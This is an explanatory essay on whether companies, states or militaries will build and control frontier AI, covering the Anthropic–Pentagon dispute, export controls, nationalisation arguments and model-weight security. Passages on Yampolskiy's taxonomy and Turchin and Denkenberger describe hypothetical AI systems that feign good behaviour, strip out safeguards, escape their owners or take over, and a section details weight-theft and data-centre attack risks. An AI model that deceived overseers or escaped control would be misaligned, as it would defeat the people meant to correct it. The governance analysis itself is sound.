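# Companies and militaries as developers of the most powerful AI, and their use of autonomous weapons, malware and information warfare

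## The question, the actors and the terms

AI governance is the study of how societies direct and restrain artificial intelligence (AI). Two claims recur in its literature on the control of advanced AI. The first is that large companies, states and their militaries, or both together will build and control the most powerful AI, because nobody else has the money, computing power and legal authority. The second is that they will use it for automated killing, malware (software that enters, damages or spies on computers without their owners' consent) and information warfare, in which a state uses covert persuasion and control of information against an opponent.

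Either of the two claims can be true without the other. A company could build the strongest model in the world and sell it only to banks. An army can put a simple image-recognition program on a drone without owning anything close to the strongest model. So evidence that armies use AI to kill does not show that they use the most powerful AI for it.

A model's developer, owner, controller and user can also be different parties, as in one recent case involving four. Anthropic, an American AI company, developed a family of models named Claude. Its shareholders own the company, and any member of the public has been able to become one since it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, as the Romanian newspaper Adevărul reported in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. American military personnel used Claude, reportedly even in the January 2026 operation that captured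 the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The leaders of the US Defense Department decided whether they could keep using it. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes". By September 2026 the department had moved Maven, Palantir's military software system, to other developers' models, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

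Anthropic and the department disagreed over control, meaning the power to decide what a model may do and who may run it. Anthropic kept its restrictions and the department kept its terms, so the department gave up the model and stopped being a customer.

### Training, compute and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. A general-purpose model can summarise a text, write computer code and describe a picture, whereas older software did a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build such a model. They start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In pre-training, the stage that uses the most computing power, the developer feeds the network billions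 or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Pre-training takes weeks or months and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, or trains the model further on examples from a single field such as radiology. This stage takes less computing power than pre-training but much more human labour.

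Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Running the finished model, called inference, also takes compute each time someone asks it a question. Newer "reasoning" models need more because they generate long intermediate steps before they answer. An organisation that has a model but few chips can therefore serve only a few users, or serve them slowly.

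Training an AI model produces its weights, which are data that anyone with access can copy. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run or alter the model without asking the developer. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights and cannot recall the copies afterwards.

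Outsiders can also gain some of a model's ability while its weights stay secret. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. This works even on closed models because it requires only their answers. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that distillation cannot itself advance the frontier, since the stronger model must already exist.

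Different organisations can carry out different stages of development. Some developers rent their chips from specialised providers, and a company can build a product around a model that another company trained. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a military that could never carry out pre-training may be able to adapt a finished model to its own purposes.

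### The early lists of suspects

Writers on AI safety named likely wrongdoers years before models of this kind existed. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) asked who might want to create a malevolent AI, meaning a system whose designers intend harm. They took the idea from computer security, where researchers publish attack methods so that others can prepare defences.

The list has eleven entries. Militaries come first, developing cyber-weapons and robot soldiers "to achieve dominance". Governments come second, seeking to establish hegemony, control people or bring down other governments, and corporations come third, seeking a monopoly by illegal means. The rest are villains who want to take over the world, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, suicidal people, psychopaths who want fame, criminals who want to use a machine to avoid risk themselves, people who deny that AI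 is dangerous and so take no precautions, and unethical safety researchers who need funding.

Every entry in the list pairs an actor with a motive. Pistono and Yampolskiy grant that these actors differ in resources and competence, but they do not ask which of them could build such a system or explain the order of the list. A cult and an army appear side by side as if they had the same chance of building one. The word "malevolent" also covers very different conduct, such as an army using a robot soldier within the laws of war and a cult building a machine to end the world.

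They came closer to an argument about means when they discussed secrecy. They wrote that anyone who wants to build a harmful system benefits from closed source code and the absence of an oversight board, and that the law already protects closed code through copyright, patents, trade secrets and appeals to national security. Companies and states have this legal protection, which criminals mostly lack. They were undecided about open source code, because more people could find and fix faults, but people without much technical skill could also turn a safe product into a harmful one. They welcomed the founding of OpenAI, then a non-profit with more than $1 billion in pledges, as a promising step. By July 2025, the Pentagon had chosen OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to help develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use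 of AI*).

A year earlier, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) had made the case for worrying about deliberate harm. It sorted dangerous systems by the cause of the danger and by whether the danger arose before or after deployment, when a system goes into use.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A military builds a robot soldier or cyber-weapon; an insider sabotages the code | A hacker reverses a system's goal; a user orders it to commit a crime |
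| By mistake | Designers give it goals that conflict with human values | It misreads a command, or obeys a foolish one |
| Environment | People run software from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A superhuman system strips out its safeguards, or feigns good behaviour until it can take over |

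Yampolskiy concluded that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a deliberate designer can build in every fault that might otherwise arise by accident. A designer can do this, but that establishes his conclusion only for designers who want as much harm as possible. An army wants a weapon that obeys it, and a company wants a product it can keep selling, so both have reason to keep most of those faults out. The argument also doesn't show how likely deliberate harm is. On that point, Yampolskiy stated that militaries funded a majority of AI researchers, but gave no figure or reference to support this.

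In one cell of his table, he expected off-the-shelf AI to which a buyer would "just add goals", and a general-purpose model on subscription is close to that. A criminal or a ministry with access to such a model doesn't need to create one, so a list of would-be creators is a poor guide to who the users will be.

In the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Allen and Chan (2017) compared AI with four earlier technologies that had changed warfare (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological) and expected its effect to be at least as large. Contrary to Yampolskiy's remark about funding, they found that most advances were coming from the private sector and universities, and that private funding far exceeded the US government's.

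They concluded from the history of nuclear technology that radical technology brings radical policy, and they expected some governments to take measures perhaps as extraordinary as those of the early nuclear decades. They doubted that prohibitions would work. An 1899 treaty banned weapons on aircraft but did not prevent air war in the First World War, and they thought the military use of AI would probably be just as hard to stop. Biological weapons were a more hopeful example, because the United States moved from developing them to voluntary restraint once the weapons became cheaper and simpler to make. They advised that government must promote and restrain commerce at the same time. They wanted more money for In-Q-Tel, a fund that links American intelligence agencies with technology companies, and described relations between the government and some leading AI laboratories as tense.

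The choice of cases limits what the comparison can prove, because Allen and Chan picked technologies that had already transformed warfare. Their sample could not include one that armies tried and found of little use. Nuclear weapons are also a doubtful guide to the ownership of AI, since the American state paid for the bomb from the start, while most of the money for AI came from private investors.

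### Who holds the frontier in late 2026

Companies develop the most powerful AI. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba released new flagship models, all of which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as closed-weight. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that scores models on a common set of tests, placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its maximum setting, though at the next setting down the top models tied at 62, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Open-weight models trail closed ones. In September, on an earlier version of its index, Artificial Analysis gave the two leading closed models 53 points and the third-strongest open-weight model 42.

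The public record suggests that militaries mostly buy general-purpose models rather than train them. The Pentagon runs commercial frontier models on classified and unclassified networks, and on 31 August 2026 it announced that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, which show close dealings with the same group of companies. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that it buys from several companies at once because the lead changes every month, perhaps every week. All of this evidence is American, and it would not reveal a secret training programme in the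 United States or elsewhere.

A buyer also has to accept the supplier's terms. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Different parts of a government can treat the same supplier differently. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from defence work. In October the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, agreed a discount on Anthropic's Claude for agencies in all three branches, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

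### Four views on control

How long this arrangement will last is a matter of dispute, and there are four main views.

- Large companies will go on building frontier AI and will keep control of it, with states as their customers and regulators.
- States will take control of development. A government could direct a single national project, or nationalise a developer, which means taking ownership. It could also leave the owners in place and steer the company through contracts, security rules and regulation, an arrangement that some writers call soft nationalisation.
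- Companies and militaries will develop the technology together, the companies bringing models and engineers and the militaries bringing money, secret data and legal cover.
- Neither will manage to keep it to themselves, because weights leak, rivals publish comparable models and imitation gets cheaper.

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the American research institute RAND, describes a similar set of futures: American companies in the lead, a takeover by the US government, a surprise breakthrough in China, and an international consortium of governments, companies and universities. The consortium is largely civilian, unlike the military partnership in the third view. The paper also partly supports the fourth view. It argues that AI lacks the chokepoints that make nuclear material controllable, and that data and computing power are widely available to large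 and small companies. The claim about data and computing power is hard to reconcile with the price of a leading system today.

Cost is one point on which the views differ. If each generation of models costs much more than the last, only a few companies and the richest states can stay at the frontier. But if distillation and cheaper hardware let others catch up within months, being first is worth less.

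Legal authority also matters. A government that can compel a developer to hand over its model weights is in a far stronger position than one that can only refuse to buy. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon has so far used the weaker power. Its designation of Anthropic excludes the company as a supplier but does not give the Pentagon the model. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

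The views also depend on what AI adds to each of the three uses. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, may need only a small model that fits on board. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software may benefit from the strongest model available. In influence operations, access to an audience may matter more than the quality of the text. States have a motive to seize or share control of the strongest model where it makes the difference. If a cheap model is enough, the criminals and cults further down Pistono and Yampolskiy's list also become serious candidates.

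## The case that large companies will build it and keep control

The main argument that large companies will keep control of frontier AI is financial. A company can sell a good model and spend the income on a better one, whereas an army earns nothing from the models it builds.

### How one model pays for the next

A developer trains a model, sells access to it, and spends the income on compute and staff to train a better one. The better model attracts new customers and takes on more of the existing customers' work, so income rises and the developer can afford a larger training run. Investors speed up this cycle by providing money in expectation of later revenue, which lets the developer order chips and data centres years before customers have paid for them.

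Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, let outsiders check this cycle against a frontier developer's accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* puts the company's revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2025, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue. A year later it spent nearly four times as much on them, but this was only 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Most of Anthropic's customers pay according to how much they use its models. Much of the growth came from existing customers, since a group that had spent $100 a year earlier was now spending about $900.

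Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while losses deepened at OpenAI, its main rival. So Anthropic's customers had begun to pay for the cycle, while OpenAI still relied on investors to fund it.

It is harder to prove that better models cause the higher revenue, because demand for AI was rising anyway. Some evidence comes from the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 45%, which was slow for the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slow growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'.

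A company that falls behind in this cycle also has less money to develop its next model. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Why militaries stay outside the cycle

An army depends on its next budget to fund its next model, because it has no customers who pay more when its model improves. Even if a US military agency had such customers, it could not easily keep their payments, because the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires agencies to hand money they receive to the Treasury unless Congress has made an exception.

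The Pentagon starts planning its budget about two years before it spends the money, and a frontier AI developer may replace its best model more than once in that time. Congress approves the money for particular purposes. If it does so late, the department mostly has to continue existing programmes and cannot start new ones.

Procurement rules cause delay too. A government buyer normally has to write down what it wants, invite bids and answer complaints from losing bidders. This process suits buying a ship, whose design can stay the same for years, better than training a frontier model, because the team changes its plans whenever an experiment fails.

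Pavel and colleagues name uncompetitive pay as another reason the US government understands AI less well than private developers. Civil servants' salaries follow published scales, and the government cannot offer its engineers shares.

Military research programmes have also been small by the industry's current standards. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a $2 billion investment in AI over five years, according to Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*. Anthropic spent more than four times that on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

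The size of the civilian market affects design as well as funding. FitzGerald and Parziale (2017), in *As technology goes democratic, nations lose military control*, argued that developers pay more attention to hundreds of millions of ordinary users than to the far fewer in governments and armed forces. Militaries then have little say in how the technology develops.

A legislature could remove most of these obstacles. Congress can raise pay, waive procurement rules and approve secret funding, and in the Second World War the United States gathered the money and physicists for the atomic bomb within a few years. The obstacles explain why armies do not compete with AI companies in ordinary times, but they are less likely to stop them in an emergency.

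### Two accounts of a company-led future

Mary Cummings of Duke University argued in January 2017 that commercial research would leave militaries behind. Her paper became a chapter of *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), a report from the British foreign-affairs institute Chatham House. She compared research spending from 2014 to 2016 and found that aerospace and defence companies spent about 15% as much as information and communication companies worldwide. The car industry spent three times as much as aerospace and defence.

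Engineers moved to companies with more money. Google bought Boston Dynamics, once the leading American military robotics company, in 2013, and Uber hired 40 roboticists from a Carnegie Mellon University centre in 2015. Cummings also blamed the armed forces' preferences. The US Navy turned the X-47, planned as an autonomous fighter and bomber, into a refuelling tanker. The Air Force considered building more F-22 fighters, which cost $68,362 an hour to operate. A Predator drone cost $3,679 an hour and could do most of the same work apart from air-to-air combat.

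Cummings asked whether militaries might end up leasing critical AI services from Google, Amazon or Facebook. Ivers (2017), in *Who will have the AI edge?*, highlighted two dangers from Cummings's paper: that governments would come to rely on private industry for their knowledge of AI, and that autonomous systems would go into use without the testing militaries usually demand.

The leasing prediction has held up well, since the Pentagon now runs models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Her account of the technology has held up less well. She expected the change to come mainly through driverless cars and drones, and thought the average American would probably have a driverless vehicle before soldiers did. Nearly ten years later, most Americans still drive themselves. She also called the advances in machine learning "evolutionary and not revolutionary", but general-purpose models have since improved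 much faster than that suggests. She was right that money and engineers would move to companies, but those models turned out to matter more than driverless cars and drones.

In the company-led scenario of the RAND paper by Pavel and colleagues, private corporations direct almost all research funding, and technical talent keeps moving to Silicon Valley. The government waits to buy what companies invent, and it does not meaningfully regulate AI or change how the companies behave. Pavel and colleagues wrote the scenario for experts to criticise and gave no probability for it. The parts about funding, talent and purchasing describe 2026 fairly well, but the government has become much less passive. In June 2026 it ordered restrictions on access to two of Anthropic's models.

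### Electricity and the bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would consider an AI version of the Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027. Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, denied that a state takeover follows from Aschenbrenner's premises. He accepted most of them, including that investment would grow enormously, that it would produce AI able to do all intellectual jobs, and that military competition would depend on such AI.

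Tabarrok's main example is electricity. It spread fast, and every tank and missile depends on it, but no government launched a Manhattan Project to control it. He says much the same of explosives, steel, computing and the internet. He thinks this is because a state can protect a military secret by guarding only the last few steps of production. A rival with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers, so the government can leave the earlier steps open and buy what it needs.

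Whether this works for AI depends on how much a military has to add to a general-purpose model to make it useful in war. Tabarrok thought a military would have to add a lot. He pointed to SWE-bench, a test of real programming tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks unaided and 14 to 23% when it ran inside Devin, a program that let it work through a task in steps. An army could likewise buy the model and add its own data and tools, which it would keep secret.

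The history of electricity is less private than Tabarrok suggests. *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes how the United States began a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River during the First World War, because its method of making explosives needed huge amounts of power. Henry Ford bid for the site in 1921, but Congress turned him down, and the Tennessee Valley Authority later extended public control over the region's electricity. Britain and France nationalised their electricity industries after the Second World War, and the Pentagon paid for the network that grew into the internet. None of these was a secret project that absorbed a whole industry, so Tabarrok's narrow claim still holds, but they show that a technology can be useful to everyone and still come partly under state ownership.

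Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. That makes the present calls look less unusual, but it doesn't show how often earlier ones succeeded.

AI resembles electricity in some respects and the bomb in others.

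| | Electricity | Frontier AI | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian demand | Nearly every home and business | Large and growing | None |
| Who paid at the start | Mostly private investors | Mostly private investors | The American state |
| Hardest step for a rival | None that one state can withhold | Obtaining advanced chips and large data centres | Producing enriched uranium or plutonium |
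| What a thief can take | Only the current itself | The weights, which are the finished model | Designs, which are useless without the material |
| Further work to make a weapon | A great deal | Depends on the use | None |

The civilian market is the best reason to expect companies to stay in charge, because a state that took over the industry would have to supply millions of customers or cut them off. The need for scarce chips makes company control less likely, because a government could control the chips. Theft is also a greater worry than in either comparison, which gives a state a reason to get involved in a developer's security even if it doesn't want to own the developer.

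Tabarrok's argument about the last few steps works better for some weapons than for others. An attack drone needs an airframe, sensors and explosives, and an army can keep those to itself. Codebreaking needs much less. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it threatens nobody's messages yet. But a company's model found it, and intelligence agencies would want such a method and would have little to add to it. The Devin example also partly weakens Tabarrok's argument, because if a small company can add the missing steps cheaply, a rival state can too.

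In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, Leicht doubted Aschenbrenner's forecast because of its timing. Aschenbrenner expected a government to act after some shock, and expected AI to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year. Leicht replied that early human-level systems would probably not cause a large enough shock, and that afterwards there would be too little time to organise a huge state project. The shock would have to come in a narrow window, and a failed attack or more urgent news could make the government miss that window.

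The order of June 2026 weakens this argument in one respect. The American government acted before any catastrophe by restricting access, which takes much less time than setting up a national project. Leicht's reasoning is still a good objection to a new Manhattan Project, but a government that uses simpler powers does not face the same deadline.

He also asked why a company would build AGI if it expected the state to take it away. He suggested that companies might deliberately keep their AI below the level that alarms governments, or hide their progress, understate what their models can do, and lobby against interference. He also doubted that sales in the meantime would be large enough to keep investors paying, though Anthropic's revenue has been large enough so far.

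The evidence on concealment is mixed. Ya Libnan reports that on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government authority to block training or releases, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Companies that wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to ask for this. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. If he is right, the proposals are a way of influencing the political process.

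### Companies as powers in their own right

A company can affect a war by deciding where its service works. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began supplying Ukraine with Starlink satellite internet soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces came to depend on it to communicate and control drones.

In September 2023 a published extract from Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* claimed that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022, which stopped Ukrainian drone boats on their way to attack the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had not been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account accordingly. In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate incident, citing unnamed sources who said that Musk had ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine in late September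 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost their connections. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Musk held no public office in 2022, but his refusal limited what a national army could do. He later said that American sanctions had kept the service off in Crimea and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under contract, which gave the American government a more formal role.

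The developer of a closed-weight model can withdraw it in a similar way. The developer's power over a customer depends on whether the customer has an alternative. Ukraine had no equal substitute for Starlink in 2022, but the Pentagon could replace Claude with models from several other companies. A developer would have the kind of power SpaceX had only if its model were much better than all the others.

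A company might build the most powerful AI by keeping its best model for internal use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's use of AI in its own work has grown. Early chatbots wrote short pieces of code, later systems edited whole files, and current ones run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other AI agents. The next stage might be for AI systems to build and train their own successors, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop". Zvi reads the prospectus as making this the core of the company's business plan.

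A company that reached this stage could improve its models without showing them to any customer. Its competitors and its own government would see only the older models on sale, and might not know how far behind they were. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives some idea of how far this has gone. It reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research progress. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that AI-assisted research may advance its models faster than its safety work. Amodei has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a new model to build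 the next one.

A company could also use a private model to search for flaws in other organisations' software, as the encryption finding suggests, or to try to profit from trading and new inventions. But the company would earn nothing directly from a model that nobody can buy. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but its purchase commitments and leases average more than $100 billion a year until 2030. Without sales or new investors, its savings would cover those bills for little more than a year.

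Control by a company can also mean control by very few people. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the investors who own most of the company's economic value cannot outvote them on those matters. Four of the founders can decide an ordinary question. A separate trust elects most of the board.

### Permission from the state

The main objection to the company-led view is that companies control their models only as long as a state lets them. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, the German broadcaster DW reported, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic could offer Fable worldwide again only after the Commerce Department lifted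 the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

People who expect companies to keep control can reply that such orders also harm the government. In the passage that Willison quoted, Ball pointed out that investors are funding data centres because they assume American companies can sell AI worldwide. Nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred companies on an approved list. If restrictions lasted, the investment would dry up, and the government would lose the industry whose lead it wanted to protect. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, which fits this argument, although Lutnick's account suggests that the government lifted them because it had got what it wanted.

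A second reply concerns what a state would gain by seizing a developer. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* treats this as a question of coercion and tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A government could take the weights and the buildings, but it would still need the researchers to train the next model, and they could resign. This makes a frontier developer hard for a state to replace, but it gives the developer much less protection against an order to stop selling an existing model.

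## The case that states will take control of development

The American government's orders of June 2026 restricted who could use certain models but left the companies to develop them. Some writers expect states to take control of development as AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

1. The most advanced AI will decide which states hold military power.
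2. States will recognise this while they can still act on it.
3. Private companies cannot protect such AI from foreign intelligence services.
4. States will therefore take control of its development.

Someone who accepts the first three statements can still reject the fourth, because a state may be able to protect a company's AI without directing how the company develops it.

### Whether AI will decide military power

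Aschenbrenner stated the boldest version of the first premise in Situational Awareness. He expected superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thought a lead of a few months could decide a war. He had in mind superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before the country could launch them.

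No existing system comes close to this, so the premise is an extrapolation. It also assumes that a state could quickly turn more capable software into usable weapons, which still takes factories and testing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists that conversion among the difficult challenges a national project would face. However, a government may act on the premise whether or not it is true, because its officials only have to believe that a rival could win a war this way.

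In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger built on Omohundro's idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. They argued that military strength was another of these subgoals, because an AI whose goals covered the whole Earth would have to overcome rivals.

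They then compared two ways an AI might improve itself until it became superintelligent. In the first, it rebels against its owners early and has to escape while rebuilding itself. These tasks conflict because escaping favours a small program that attends to the outside world, whereas self-improvement takes a larger program and long attention to its own workings. In the second, the AI cooperates with its owners, who can help if it gets stuck and don't try to stop it. If many teams are competing, the team with a cooperative AI should therefore progress fastest.

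This early advantage comes from cooperation between an AI and its owners, so a company could have it as easily as an army. Turchin and Denkenberger thought military projects would have it because the winning owners would want power over the outside world rather than answers to "exotic math problems", and such owners would most likely be military. This argument about motive is weaker, because a company that sells AI agents also wants them to be effective in the outside world, and Anthropic's encryption finding came from a mathematical problem.

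Turchin and Denkenberger also observed that companies and universities were leading the race, and that a company like Google might offer the best conditions for such a project. They thought government agencies might seize civilian research once its military value became clear, as happened at the start of the Manhattan Project. Their paper therefore better supports the prediction that states will take over companies' work than the prediction that a military project will lead from the start.

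### Whether states will see it in time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the second premise as an open question in *Superintelligence* (2014), asking whether authorities would foresee an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI's ability as it improves itself. Intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking for promising AI projects at the time, presumably because hardly anyone thought superintelligence was near. If respected scientists came to think it was, the agencies would probably start monitoring the people working on it. Any project that made enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized", and governments might regulate or outlaw other civilian work. Bostrom described what states could do if they were paying attention, but did not predict that they would be.

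He expected monitoring to be difficult because AI research required only a personal computer, although he thought agencies could keep track of the few projects with the most resources. The leading projects are much easier to find now that they need huge data centres.

Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called the passage politically naive, partly for assuming that technology companies were not already tied to national security. A state with close ties to a company may hear of a breakthrough early, but it may also see less need to take the company over.

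A government can know that AI matters without knowing how far a particular developer has got. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) found that the American government knew little about developers' progress. Researchers told them that some AI companies dealt with officials through policy teams, which filtered what the government heard. American agencies cannot freely spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can try to. Harris and Harris concluded that China might at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government did.

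The government has probably learned more since then, notably from its talks with Anthropic over the June controls. But those talks concerned models already on sale, and officials would find it harder to track a model that a company kept for internal use.

Aschenbrenner's own historical example raises a doubt about whether a government would act in time. Einstein wrote to the American president in 1939 to warn him about an atomic bomb. The government set up a committee and gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full project began only that December. The United States still built the bomb first, but a government that took two years to respond would be too late if AI advanced as fast as Aschenbrenner expects.

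Harris and Harris see the same difficulty with funding. Congress would probably pay for a national project only after alarming demonstrations of what AI could do, and by then it might be too late to build a secure one.

### Whether companies can protect the weights

If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer immediately loses its lead in training. In 2024 RAND published a scale of security levels (SL) for AI developers, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Harris and Harris describe the three highest levels and what security specialists told them about reaching those levels.

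| Level | Attackers it should stop | What specialists said |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, terrorists and insiders | States train or back some of these groups, so it takes many measures from the levels above |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in most of their standard operations | At least 18 months to two years of work, with massive investment |
| SL5 | The best of those organisations, in operations they treat as a top priority | Almost certainly new data centres, designed for security from the start |

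At SL5, a developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, disables most communication in the hardware and inspects devices routinely. It also defends against side-channel attacks, in which a spy learns what a computer is doing from the power it uses or the signals it gives off. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which an attacker worked out the structure of a small AI model from its hardware's power consumption.

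*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. One reason is that only intelligence agencies know about the most advanced methods of attack, so companies don't know everything they have to defend against. A company also cannot investigate its employees as thoroughly as a state can, or threaten a foreign government with retaliation. Many data-centre components come from China, and it would take years to move their production elsewhere.

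Even perfect protection of the weights would leave other secrets exposed, because an isolated network doesn't stop people from sharing them in conversation. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain some discoveries to another in ten minutes, and that a single discovery might make training ten times more efficient.

### What Harris and Harris found

Over 12 months, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people for their investigation, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, former intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and data-centre builders. In November 2024 they and former special forces operators inspected a data centre that had cost about $2 billion. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. A simple,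 cheap addition could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

A former OpenAI researcher described two serious flaws in the company's security. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers undetected. He said people had reported the flaws to management and security staff, who left them unfixed for months.

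The report's most alarming claim is that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. This rests largely on the judgement of people with backgrounds in intelligence and defence, including a former official with long experience of counterintelligence. The public record supports only the narrower claim that spies have targeted the industry and sometimes succeeded. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and hackers who tried to trick OpenAI employees into giving them access.

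Outsiders cannot check much of the rest, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and large parts of the text are blacked out. Many interviewees also spent their careers looking for security threats, which gives them expertise but may incline them to assume the worst. Harris and Harris also guess that, since they had heard about the flaws at OpenAI, China probably had too. Their April 2025 report acknowledges that most of the developers had recently improved their security.

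State control would not guarantee secrecy either. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that espionage helped the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and that the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on secrets deliberately. The Manhattan Project's most important work leaked even though the project was under military command.

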